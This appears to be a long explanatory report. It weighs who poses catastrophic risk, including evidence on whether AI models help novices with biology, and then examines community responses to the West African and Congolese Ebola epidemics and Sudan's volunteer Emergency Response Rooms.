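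The two views lead to different policies. Montague wants intelligence agencies to look for large, conspicuous weapons programmes, and he regards controls on who may use biotechnology as mostly damaging. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk is likely to come from the many people who would attempt a catastrophe if the technology became easy to use. It therefore favours screening DNA orders and restricting what AI models will help with. Which approach is better depends largely on whether AI is moving weak actors from 0.3 towards 0.5.

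### Whether AI improves a novice's chances

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a working laboratory to teach themselves tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the ordinary internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

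AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the researchers tracked. The exception was the final stage of molecular cloning, a task for which the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

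Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may not have helped at all. If gains of that size had multiplied across three independent core tasks, nearly 18% of the AI group would have finished. Either the gains did not compound, or the trial was too small to show it, since only nine people finished.

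In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, considers a larger effect, in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan a satisfactory attack. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, the annual chance that a lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a lower median rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's central guess is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. That would be dreadful, but it is a tiny fraction of humanity and is compatible with Montague's view that something much worse would need far more resources.

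The trial showed no sign of a gain of ten percentage points from the models of mid-2025, but those models are now well over a year old. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold, for existing chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

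Companies made these assessments of their own products, and they may treat a model as dangerous partly out of caution. Still, the assessments suggest that a novice's chances with known agents have risen since the trial, though nobody has measured the increase in a laboratory.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. It breaks the expected harm into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of successful attacks. An AI model can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informer. That could draw in more attackers and improve their plans. Beyond knowledge, though, attackers still need to buy the materials, build the device and get it past a guard. Several attackers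 used AI for planning in 2025, but Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that it made their attacks more effective.

Fighting in a war gives people practical skills that they cannot get from a chatbot. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, although cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues think that such transfers of skill will probably make terrorist attacks more successful, and that AI assistance may eventually do the same. They rate how confident they are that a risk will rise, but not by how much, so "highly likely" can describe a very small increase.

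Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a passage in which Cassidy Nelson, whose model is described above, and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that AI companies focus too heavily on a single attacker with a virus. This focus leaves states and organised terrorist groups with much less scrutiny, although better-resourced actors are the more likely culprits in Nelson's own model.

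### Harm that nobody wants

Luke Kemp, who surveyed the treaties on global hazards with Rhodes, thinks it is a mistake to look for the danger among people who want to end the world. In an article quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, he writes that the source of the danger is always "secretive, unchecked, power". Nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI come from a few armed forces and industries, and no one can build a nuclear arsenal at home.

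FJehn gives figures for this argument. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of nuclear weapons, and 28 companies make and maintain the American ones. About 100 producers account for the great majority of carbon dioxide emissions, and only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. The emissions figure depends on holding producers responsible for the fuel their customers burn, but the general point about concentration still holds.

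Kemp addresses who creates the danger, while Sandberg and Nelson address who could carry out a deliberate attack, so neither argument proves the other. "Unchecked power" also covers several problems that need different remedies.

Motive is the least promising explanation. In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp calls the corporations responsible "psychopathic", but heating the planet is not an oil company's purpose in selling oil. FJehn says that fossil fuel companies knew about global warming for decades and paid for misinformation about it. If so, they foresaw a harm they did not want and concealed it for profit. Secrecy was central to that, and journalists, courts and whistleblowers can counter it.

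People can cause a catastrophe through negligence without secrecy or great power. Torres thinks far more people could cause one by mistake than would ever do so on purpose, and cites a US government laboratory that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous bird flu. Torres asks what would happen with millions of hobbyists if even regulated professionals make such mistakes. The danger from negligence could grow as the technology spreads to small actors, which is the opposite of what Kemp describes. Inspections and safety rules help, but they are easier to apply to one large laboratory than to many small ones at home.

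Kemp's phrase describes competition least well. Two nuclear powers can know a good deal about each other's arsenals and still keep building weapons. An AI company whose leaders are honest and worried may still believe that slowing down would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Exposing the company or replacing its chief executive would not remove the pressure to compete. Only rules that bind all the competitors would do that, and those are hard to get, for the reasons Nathan and Hyams's interviewees gave.

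On present evidence, powerful institutions are the greater danger, mostly because of what they might do through carelessness or under pressure. Concentrating the danger in a few institutions has one advantage that is easy to miss in Kemp's argument. A government can find and inspect 28 weapons contractors or a handful of AI companies, but it cannot find everyone with a grudge.

An insider also combines the two kinds of threat, having a private motive and access to an institution's equipment. The "disgruntled postdocs" in the subtitle of Sandberg and Nelson's paper are such insiders. Kallenborn and Ackerman think the most likely way for terrorists to turn an asteroid towards Earth would be through a sympathiser inside the space agency. A small group that could not build a laboratory might need only one member who works in one, which is why some high-security laboratories screen their staff.

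## Churches, mosques, aid groups and companies in the West African Ebola epidemic

The Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone between 2013 and 2016 began naturally. It infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, more than any other Ebola epidemic. The virus spread mainly when families nursed the sick and buried the dead. Families, churches and mosques had control over these practices, while health ministries had little.

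The first known patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. In late January a team that included staff from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) went to investigate. The team saw bacteria under the microscope and concluded that the disease was probably cholera, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic*. The Pasteur Institute identified Ebola only in late March, CIDRAP's *WHO looks back on year-long Ebola battle* reported. By then the virus had crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone.

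In *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015), WHO explained why this outbreak grew so much larger than earlier ones. Earlier outbreaks had mostly stayed in remote villages in equatorial Africa, and responders had ended them within three months. The disease was new to West Africa, where there were only one or two doctors for nearly 100,000 people and families constantly travelled across borders. The virus reached all three capitals. By the end of 2014 it had infected nearly 700 health workers and killed more than half of them.

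### How funerals spread the virus

People catch Ebola by touching the blood, vomit or other fluids of someone who is ill or has died, and the body contains the most virus around the time of death. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a review of the epidemic, explains that Christians in the affected countries wash and dress the dead and close their eyelids, while Muslims wash them and wrap them in a white cloth. Relatives wash the body with bare hands, other mourners touch or kiss it, and the family may then share out belongings that still carry the virus. Symptoms take between two days and three weeks to appear. By then, infected guests from other villages have gone home, where someone nurses them and, if they die, their relatives prepare another funeral.

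Kissing the dead was the most common high-risk act among Liberians who attended the funerals of Ebola victims, according to *Risk behaviour associated with contracting the Ebola virus at funerals*. Some rarer customs were riskier. WHO reported that some mourners in Liberia and Sierra Leone bathed in water used to rinse a corpse, and that people due to succeed a prominent member of a secret society sometimes slept near that member's body for several nights.

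A single funeral could start a large outbreak. About 100 people attended one in Guinea in December 2014, and the CDC, the US public health agency, linked 85 confirmed cases to it. Sierra Leone's epidemic began when a patient came from Guinea for treatment and infected a healer. Epidemiologists traced 365 deaths to the healer's funeral, Arizona Public Radio reported. Many poor people went to healers first because government clinics were hard to reach, so healers were among the first to touch the sick and to die.

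Officials gave very different figures for the share of cases that funerals caused. Guinea's health ministry linked 60% of its cases to traditional burials, and WHO staff in Sierra Leone linked 80%. When it announced new burial rules, WHO (2014) put the share of infections that happened during burials at 20% or more. These figures probably measure different things. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* (Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues, 2017) cites early tracing data on 701 confirmed patients, of whom 10% had touched an infected person only after that person died and another 21% had done so both before and after. People in the second group may well have caught the virus while the patient was alive, so the lower figures are a safer guide to how many cases better burials alone could have prevented.

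### Burials without rites

From August 2014, a trained team had to carry out every burial in Sierra Leone, whether or not the dead person had Ebola, according to *Rural populations exposed to Ebola Virus Disease respond positively*. The team sprayed the corpse with chlorine, put it in a body bag and buried it with minimal ceremony. At first the family could not attend.

For *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), Nielsen, Kidd and colleagues watched burial teams at work in three districts of Sierra Leone in September 2014. A body could wait up to five days for collection. Teams loaded unmarked body bags together into the backs of trucks. At King Tom cemetery in Freetown, they sometimes put more than one body in an unmarked grave and piled used protective clothing on top, and managers kept relatives out. People objected much less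 where residents dug the grave themselves and watched the team bury the body, although this finding comes from only 15 short interviews.

Liberia's president ordered the cremation of everyone in Monrovia who died of suspected Ebola. CIDRAP's *Revamped WHO burial protocols underscore dignity, religious practices* reported that demand for treatment beds then fell, and that health officials suspected families were nursing relatives at home and burying them in secret. Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues (2015) found in *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* that unofficial teams were offering graves for a fee. Some residents said that rich families bribed the official team to look away. Poor families had to keep the body at home or send it to the crematorium. Most people accepted that cremation was necessary in August and September, when there were too many bodies to bury,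 but resented that it continued after deaths had fallen.

According to *The impact of traditional and religious practices on the spread of Ebola*, some teams also buried people before telling their relatives, and some families stopped reporting deaths as a result. Hidden deaths were especially dangerous because families washed the bodies as usual and nobody traced the people who had touched them. Nobody knows how many such burials took place. Nielsen and colleagues say only that undignified burials might have helped the virus keep spreading.

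Other official measures caused distrust. Early health messages stressed that Ebola had no cure, so many families saw no reason to give up a dying relative to strangers. In August a crowd mobbed a holding centre in West Point, a Monrovia slum, after a rumour that it was an ordinary clinic, according to WHO's *Why the Ebola outbreak has been underestimated*. That month the government also used troops to seal off the whole neighbourhood, and one person died in the clashes. In Forécariah, Guinea, epidemiologists fled from a crowd of more than 3,000 armed youths. Several attacks seriously injured Red Cross burial volunteers, though WHO staff noticed that teams with local members generally met less resistance.

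### How clergy helped to change the rules

Religious leaders were unreliable allies at first. A prophet in Nigeria recommended washing in salt water to ward off Ebola, and the advice spread quickly among Christians and Muslims in Sierra Leone. In Monrovia, some pastors of charismatic churches preached that the virus did not exist.

Sierra Leone's clergy already had an organisation when the crisis began. Christian and Muslim groups had formed a joint council during the civil war and helped to bring about the peace agreement. In 2014 religious leaders set up an Ebola task force. Lyons, Winters and colleagues (2025) later interviewed ten of those involved for *Building confidence in crises*. The interviewees described visiting churches and mosques together so that everyone heard the same message, and comforting quarantined families from outside their homes. They also took complaints to the government,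 which agreed, for example, to put women on the burial teams after women objected to men handling the bodies of dead women.

The leaders gave these accounts of their own success more than three years later, mostly in interviews at the charity that had coordinated their work. They said people trusted them because, unlike politicians, they were neutral and unpaid, but Lyons and colleagues point out that religion and politics are closely linked in Sierra Leone.

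The burial rules changed that autumn. On 1 October Sierra Leone approved a procedure for "safe, dignified medical burials". Families could now provide clothes, a coffin or a shroud for the dead, and watch the burial while an imam or minister prayed at a safe distance. In November WHO issued an international protocol, which it had written with the Red Cross, the World Council of Churches, Islamic Relief, Caritas and World Vision. Under it, burial teams were to meet the family before putting on protective suits, and ask what the family wanted. Relatives could help dig the grave and throw the first soil.

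Washing the dead was the hardest problem. Rehanah Sadiq, a Muslim chaplain who advised WHO, said that Islamic rulings clearly set aside the duty to wash someone who had died of Ebola. A dry ablution, a ritual cleansing without water, could replace it, along with a shroud and prayers. Grieving families needed to know that an unwashed relative had received a proper burial. Doctors could explain why washing was dangerous, but only someone with religious authority could give families that assurance.

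Between October and December 2014, more than 6,000 religious leaders in Sierra Leone trained to promote safe burials. *Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices* (Lyons, Winters and colleagues, 2021) analysed a national survey of 3,540 people from that December. About 89% had heard an imam or pastor say in the past month that people should not touch or wash a dead body. Of those, 89% said they would accept a safe alternative to a traditional burial, compared with 77% of people who had not heard the message. They were also more likely to say they would wait at least two days for a burial team (54%, compared with 36%).

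The survey can't show that the sermons caused these differences. Only a tenth of respondents had not heard the message, and they may have differed in other ways. People may also have told interviewers what they thought was the right answer. The clergy had preached against touching or washing the corpse, but they seem to have made no difference on this point, since 95% of both groups said they would not do it. By December almost everybody knew the rule, and the sermons may have mattered more in making the official alternative acceptable.

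International responders shared only some of the work. Communities in Sierra Leone repeatedly offered volunteers to train for and carry out their own safe burials, but the responders ignored or rejected these offers.

### How many cases safe burials prevented

Tiffany and colleagues made the main estimate of what the burial programme achieved. In the summer of 2015 they investigated 45 unsafe burials in six districts across the three countries. For each burial, they asked a relative or neighbour of the deceased which people had touched the body, how they had touched it, and what had happened to them. The answers covered 310 people, of whom 203 had reportedly fallen ill.

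How many of those illnesses came from the burial? The low estimate counts only people who had touched the person after death but not before, and who reportedly had confirmed Ebola. It gives 0.64 new cases per unsafe burial. The high estimate counts everyone who fell ill or died after any contact, including people who had nursed the patient, and gives 4.74. Red Cross teams carried out 47,505 burials, and laboratory results identified 2,205 of the bodies as infected. Multiplying gives the number of cases averted:

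- low estimate: 2,205 × 0.64 ≈ 1,411
- high estimate: 2,205 × 4.74 ≈ 10,452

Tiffany and colleagues' estimates imply that this work made the epidemic about 5% to 27% smaller than it would have been without the programme. They give the reduction as 4.9% to 36.5%, but those are percentages of the cases that did occur.

The high estimate almost certainly overstates the effect of safe burials. Of the 203 people who fell ill, 120 had also had contact with the patient before death, and a safe burial would have come too late to protect many of them. Both estimates depend on what informants remembered, sometimes more than a year later, and some of the best-placed witnesses had died. The calculation also assumes that nobody touched a body before the Red Cross arrived, which is doubtful where collection took days.

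Other gaps make the estimates too low. The estimates leave out burials by other organisations and many of the Red Cross's own early ones. They count only the first round of infections, although those people could have infected others, and none of the 45 funerals spread the virus as widely as the one in Guinea linked to 85 cases. A few thousand cases averted seems a reasonable estimate, but the evidence can't narrow it much further. The evidence also covers the whole burial programme, so nobody can say how many of those cases the clergy prevented.

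Tiffany and colleagues thought getting patients into hospital early would have prevented more infections than safe burials did. People who nursed a patient were roughly three to six times as likely to catch Ebola as those who only touched the body after death.

### Médecins Sans Frontières as responder and critic

MSF provided most of the epidemic's clinical care. By mid-December 2014 it had more than 3,400 staff in the affected countries, of whom 27 had caught Ebola and 13 had died. MSF's own investigations found that the vast majority of the infected staff had caught it outside its treatment centres.

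Another charity had turned a hospital chapel in Monrovia into an isolation unit, but it left Liberia after its health workers caught the virus. MSF and the government took over, according to *Ebola Epidemic*, a report on Liberia's outbreak. In August MSF opened a larger unit, and many of its first patients were critically ill and had been waiting outside for a bed. A response that relies on charities can be fragile because a government can't order them to stay.

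WHO conceded in January 2015 that the epidemic had overwhelmed governments and their partners, including WHO itself, and that capacity had fallen short for most of the previous year. It also asked who was supposed to coordinate so many organisations doing unfamiliar work.

MSF also acted as a watchdog over the response it was part of. Pellecchia and colleagues, who documented the trade in burials, worked for MSF and criticised Liberia's forced quarantines as well as its cremations. Food reached quarantined homes only occasionally, so people had to break the rules to eat. Neighbours shunned them as "Ebola People". Near Mount Barclay, by contrast, a local leader asked 52 people who had been in contact with two patients only to be available for a daily visit. They could go out for food and work, and she persuaded one man's employer to give him leave.

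The interviews with 462 people are good evidence that coercion frightened and angered people, but weaker evidence that it spread the virus, because nobody compared infections under the two kinds of quarantine. MSF also had a stake in how others judged the response, and its staff had been on the team that mistook Ebola for cholera.

### Firestone's plantation in Liberia

The rubber company Firestone ran one of the best-documented local responses. Its Liberian plantation covered about 185 square miles and had 8,500 employees. The company housed its workers and their families, ran 27 schools and a hospital, and provided health care for about 80,000 people. *Control of Ebola Virus Disease* (Reaves, Mabande and colleagues, 2014) describes what Firestone did after an employee's wife fell ill in March 2014.

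No treatment unit in Liberia had room, so Firestone converted a clinic into a 23-bed unit in about ten days. When the virus returned in August, the company turned three schools into quarantine centres, gave each family a classroom, and supplied meals, phones and prayer services. It also trained and paid 110 supervisors and 360 other influential residents to look out for cases.

Between 1 August and 23 September the company recorded 71 cases among the people it served, or 0.09% of them. The surrounding county, Margibi, had 536 cases, or 0.23% of its population. Of 74 people who entered quarantine after high-risk contact, 21 developed Ebola, and staff moved most of them to the treatment unit within ten days. If they had fallen ill at home, many would probably have infected the relatives who nursed them.

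Firestone also prepared villages to take survivors back. Staff met each survivor's neighbours first, then brought the survivor home, accompanied by clergy and a radio crew, with a medical certificate, a mattress and a 50-kilogram bag of rice. Arwady, Garcia and colleagues (2014) found in *Reintegration of Ebola Survivors into Their Communities* that only one of the 22 survivors the unit had discharged by 1 November reported any trouble being accepted.

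The comparison with the county is encouraging, but it was not a controlled experiment. Plantation families had steadier incomes and a working hospital when many county hospitals in Liberia had closed, and either could have kept cases down. The figures cover less than two months, and Firestone did not monitor contacts in the communities around the plantation. Staff of Firestone's health service co-wrote both papers with CDC scientists.

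Reaves and colleagues doubted that most of Liberia had the resources to copy Firestone's response, and they noted that the company could redirect an organisation that already existed. Money was only part of Firestone's advantage. Quarantine was voluntary, but two-thirds of the people who entered it were employees or their dependants. They may have found it hard to refuse a request from the company that provided their wages, houses and children's schools, and nobody on the plantation had elected the people making these decisions.

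Firestone's history shows the danger of that much control. The company once ran a segregated hospital in Liberia with a better floor reserved for white patients, and malaria researchers used plantation families as subjects, according to *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research*. The company's good use of its power in 2014 is a poor reason to give other companies the same power. Paid local helpers, regular meals and a proper welcome for survivors are much easier to copy, and Mount Barclay did some of this without a company.

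### Whether the lessons reached Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has far more experience of Ebola than West Africa had. An epidemic in the eastern provinces of North Kivu and Ituri between 2018 and 2020 caused 3,317 cases, according to Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026), and killed about 2,300 people, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Lyons and colleagues note in their interview study that Congolese people distrusted local elites in recent outbreaks because they suspected powerful people of profiting from the donor money pouring in.

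The same suspicion returned in 2026, when Ebola broke out again in Ituri. A funeral again helped to start the outbreak. A nurse died in late April, mourners touched his body, and within two weeks 15 members of one family were dead, according to Truthdig's *In Congo, a Newly Complex Ebola Emergency* (2026). The usual test, which detects a different species, missed the virus. By the time a laboratory identified the rare Bundibugyo species on 15 May, officials had reported more than 60 deaths.

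The outbreak is now the second largest on record. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Conflict over bodies began almost at once. MyJoyOnline's *Attacks on Ebola centres intensify in eastern DRC amid outbreak fears* reported that in May residents of Rwampara stormed a health centre to demand the bodies of their dead. One resident told reporters that some people saw Ebola as "a business" and suspected health workers of trafficking organs. allAfrica's *Faith, Fear and Trust* reported that people in another village threatened to call armed rebels if a burial team stayed. The team left, and the family buried the body themselves.

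Some burial teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had learned from West Africa. Xinhua's *In DRC's Ebola hotspot, each burial becomes test of trust* describes a supervisor who spoke to the relatives before approaching a body, asked one of them to come in with him, and explained each step. Bagalwa and Adetayo (2026) reported in *DR Congo’s Ebola Burial Teams Battle Community Anger, Fatigue and Fear* that a catechist led a young chorister's funeral in September while the burial team stood by. The chorister's mother, who still could not touch the coffin, said that people "didn't die like this" in the past.

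Even a respectful burial procedure can't satisfy every custom. WHO Africa's *Reconciling Ebola response and community needs to prevent transmission* (2026) reports that mourners in Mutumbi lie on the body to show their love, and that one family there refused a body bag for more than 24 hours because it seemed to condemn the dead person's soul. Persuading a family to change such a rite takes someone they already trust. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who helped discover Ebola in 1976, told Xinhua that people believe instructions from their own area and doubt those from the capital, Kinshasa.

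In November MSF said that responders had again largely left traditional healers and private clinics out of their plans, although healers had been central to the spread in West Africa. Its president, Javid Abdelmoneim, complained that front-line workers had "empty hands and empty pockets" despite vast sums of aid, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb* (2026). In MSF's own wards in Ituri, only 9% of patients had been on the contact lists that health workers were following.

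MSF was not alone in this. Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's health agency, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", and said that over 65% of deaths were happening outside health centres (The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026)). Burial teams can do little to prevent relatives from being infected while nursing a patient at home.

Distrust explains only part of this. Bundibugyo has no approved vaccine or treatment, donors have cut aid, and fighting has forced health teams to evacuate. Uganda faced the same virus and declared its outbreak over in July after 20 confirmed cases. Clergy and burial teams can persuade a family to accept a safer funeral only if they can reach the house.

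## Sudan's volunteer Emergency Response Rooms

Emergency Response Rooms are neighbourhood groups of volunteers who have cooked meals, run clinics and evacuated civilians in Sudan since war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force. Most international aid groups left the capital, Khartoum, when the fighting began, The New Humanitarian's *'We Survive Together'* reported, and the army and its allies then obstructed supplies to areas the RSF held. Unlike Ebola teams in Congo, who often struggled to reach people's homes, the volunteers already lived in the neighbourhoods they served.

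### From protest committees to kitchens

The rooms grew out of resistance committees, neighbourhood groups that campaigned for democracy during the uprising of 2019. A 2021 mapping exercise found nearly 5,300 of these committees across every state. Some had set up service committees to provide things the government did not pay for. SSHAP's *Mutual aid lessons and experiences from Emergency Response Rooms in Sudan*, a social science briefing based on 12 interviews from mid-2024, traces one of the first rooms to Arkaweet, a district of Khartoum. In March 2020 two members of its service committee agreed by text message to organise a response to Covid-19. The "room" was a WhatsApp chat room. The members restarted it when bombs fell nearby on 15 April 2023.

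Volunteers also drew on *nafeer*, a Sudanese custom of calling people together for shared work. Alsanosi Adam, a journalist who coordinates the network, described the first weeks of the war in Avvenire's *I volontari che in Sudan affrontano la più grave crisi umanitaria* (2026). About 70% of Sudanese lived on daily earnings, he said, and even the rich had no more than a week's food at home. Volunteers turned schools, mosques and football pitches into kitchens, where everyone brought whatever lentils, beans or rice they had. Most people expected the war to last no more than a month, but some residents who had lived through earlier wars expected it to last much longer, so the volunteers prepared for a long war.

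### How a room works

Each room surveys its neighbourhood, lists what people need and decides what its members can provide. It usually has a programme lead, a finance officer and a reporting officer, according to Adam in Wilson Quarterly's *Volunteers open doors in Sudan typically closed to international aid groups*. One volunteer told SSHAP's interviewer that members discuss every decision at length and vote if they still disagree. In Khartoum State, seven districts each send three representatives to a kind of parliament, which has term limits and rules on including women. The neighbourhood rooms still choose their own projects.

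At first the volunteers paid for everything themselves. Money soon came from neighbours, from Sudanese abroad and from *zakat*, the Islamic charitable donation. Since 2024 some has also come from the Sudan Humanitarian Fund, a UN-run pool of donors' money. *Accelerating Localization* (Noe, 2025), a report for the campaigning group Refugees International, states that a room can request up to $5,000 without clearance and up to $20,000 with a light check. Larger sums need a one-time authorisation. International charities manage the grants, and the money can arrive within days instead of months.

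Cordaid, a Dutch charity, instead pays the Mutual Aid Sudan Coalition, a non-profit outside Sudan, which passes the money on. The Localisation Coordination Council, a Sudanese body that the rooms helped set up in late 2023, then allocates it.

In autumn 2023, ten Emergency Response Rooms (ERRs) carried out a project that began with $30,000, according to a report from Khartoum ERR (2023). Five of them gave baskets of flour, cooking oil and other basics to about 1,800 families. Kitchens in Jreif West served breakfast and dinner to 5,000 to 6,000 people a day. Volunteers in Jabra ran a health centre and a mobile first-aid service, and those on the island of Tutti restored power to a clinic that had lacked it for more than three months. Others bought fuel for water pumps or took families who needed medical care out of the city. Thieves stole some of the provisions, so the volunteers moved their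 stores and began regular stock checks. Several rooms had to stop work because of the fighting.

One organiser told UN News (2024) that volunteers had relied on youth networks and personal relationships to open safe corridors and evacuate people from neighbourhoods under attack.

After spending its money, a room accounts for it to its neighbours and to any donor who contributed. Neighbours can easily see whether a kitchen has served lunch, but they can less easily tell whether it overpaid for food. Donors make reporting harder than necessary because each agency has its own forms. A volunteer complained to SSHAP's interviewer of "really little money" and "too much compliance". Elrha's *Gisa Group* describes a project to build a shared tool for recording grants, spending and results.

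### How many people the rooms reach

Most of the figures come from the network itself or from organisations that support it. *Emergency Response Rooms work in Sudan* (Adam, 2026) counted more than 700 rooms and more than 26,000 volunteers across all 18 states in June 2026. By late November, Adam's count of volunteers was over 27,000. *Who Speaks for Sudan’s Emergency Response Rooms?*, published in African Arguments by a researcher who interviewed 15 volunteers and aid workers for a dissertation, gave lower figures of more than 20,000 volunteers in 13 states.

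The number of people helped is much less certain. The University of Sussex's *When communities lead* (2026) reports that the rooms had reached over 11.5 million people by December 2024. *Humanitarian response strategy*, from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, says that aid organisations reached 17.1 million in 2025. Adding these figures would be wrong because someone who ate at a kitchen once may count the same as someone who ate there all year, and because UN money pays for some of the rooms' kitchens, so both figures may include some of the same people.

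Counts of kitchens are more useful because a kitchen feeds people regularly. *Implications of the USAID freeze in Sudan* (2025), by ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, counted more than 1,400 kitchens in early 2025, serving up to two million people. That was perhaps one in twelve of the 24.6 million Sudanese who were short of food at the time. Even these figures should be treated with caution. In 2024 a coordinator told The New Humanitarian that 350 kitchens in Greater Khartoum were helping 500,000 families, or more than 1,400 families each. That estimate looks far too high, because ACAPS later reported 742 kitchens in Khartoum serving about 816,000 people, or 1,100 people each.

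Mutual aid groups have small budgets. The Sudan Humanitarian Fund allocated $25 million to them in 2025 and supported more than 1,000 groups, according to OCHA's *Sudan Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026*. That averages at most $25,000 a group, before intermediary charities deduct their costs.

### What the American cuts did

The United States gave about 44% of all humanitarian funding for Sudan in 2024. The kitchens run on cash they can spend as they see fit, and by some estimates the US aid agency, USAID, supplied 70–80% of it. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and within weeks more than 1,100 kitchens, almost 80% of the total, had closed, according to the BBC's *'People will starve' because of US aid cut to Sudan*.

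By mid-March the share of kitchens that were closed had fallen to about 60% (at least 900 of the 1,400), because Sudanese abroad and small local organisations had paid to reopen some. The US government had exempted emergency food aid from the freeze, but aid workers could not tell whether the exemption covered cash. ACAPS spoke to one community responder who had never heard of the exemption. At least 40 kitchens closed in Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur where there was already famine.

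That November the BBC's *Sudan's life-saving community kitchens on verge of collapse* reported that other donors had given more but could not replace the American money. The following spring Islamic Relief's *Hundreds of Sudan’s community kitchens forced to shut in last six months* reported that 354 of 844 kitchens surveyed in six states (42%) had closed. A volunteer in Khartoum said that the cost of a meal had more than doubled in six months. Islamic Relief published the survey to press governments for money, but the regional differences are informative. In North Darfur 57% of the kitchens had closed, while in North Kordofan, where security was also getting worse, nearly all had stayed open because funders had moved money there.

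Closures continued into the autumn of 2026. Dozens of kitchens in Khartoum had shut or cut back, including one that had fed more than 800 families, and people sometimes fought over portions of beans, according to UA.News' *Dozens of charity kitchens in Khartoum close or cut operations*, which cited the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The UN's 2026 appeal had raised $1.2 billion of the $2.9 billion it sought, according to UA.News' *Action Against Hunger reports acute food shortage affecting 24.6 million people*.

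### Dangers and blind spots

The war has killed 140 of the volunteers, according to African Arguments. Adam told Avvenire that some died crossing the front lines to fetch food and another died bringing truckloads of food to the besieged city of El Obeid. Volunteers told SSHAP's interviewer that both sides had arrested them, extorted money from them and accused them of spying.

Registration is a less visible form of pressure. The army controls the commission that licenses aid groups, and the RSF has created a rival body for its own territory. Volunteers who accept control by one side may no longer be able to work in the other's area, and the authorities could also dictate who gets fed. Many rooms therefore stay unregistered. Noe found that groups became more exposed as they grew richer or better known, so international prizes may put the people they honour at some risk.

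The rooms also depend on phones. They plan in chat groups, appeal for money on social media and rely on members who have fled abroad, all of which stops when the network goes down. (Satellite internet can fill the gap, but only for as long as the company that runs it allows.)

Volunteers cannot meet some needs. In a hospital in Dilling, a town in South Kordofan, three children a day died of hunger for 17 days, and nothing the volunteers tried helped. Adam said they could do little about malnutrition because there were too few doctors and nurses.

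The network also has internal problems. Under the Localisation Coordination Council's charter, Khartoum has seven seats and every other state has one, so the five Darfur states together have fewer votes than the capital. Women's rooms, which offer safe spaces and health care, have no seat and have received about 5% of the funding. Volunteers outside Khartoum told African Arguments' researcher that the council neglected their priorities. Residents can hold their local room to account fairly easily but have almost no influence over a national council that talks to donors.

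### Whether donors should fund the rooms directly

Supporters of direct funding say it is cheaper and quicker, and leaves decisions with people who know the area. Adam gives the example of a donor's fixed budget, which may pay for water tankers when repairing a well would be cheaper and last longer. Very little money goes direct at present. In 2024 the Sudan Humanitarian Fund gave Sudanese organisations only $1.4 million of its $181 million directly, the lowest share of 16 comparable UN funds.

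Large agencies have doubted whether the rooms are neutral and can account for the money. SSHAP's briefing is also somewhat cautious, because local groups are more deeply involved in local politics than outsiders and may favour people they already know. Volunteers object that they are not invited to inspect the agencies.

Not all of the rooms want direct grants. To get one from the Fund, a group must register with the army's commission, and many volunteers would rather receive the money through an international charity, which would draw the political attention and do the paperwork. Some trust foreign charities more than registered Sudanese ones because the authorities have taken over some of the Sudanese charities. Noe, who campaigns for more local control, accepts this preference for an intermediary and proposes that charities pass on at least 80% of the money meant for the rooms. An internal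 review by the Fund put the average share passed on in 2024 at nearly 70%.

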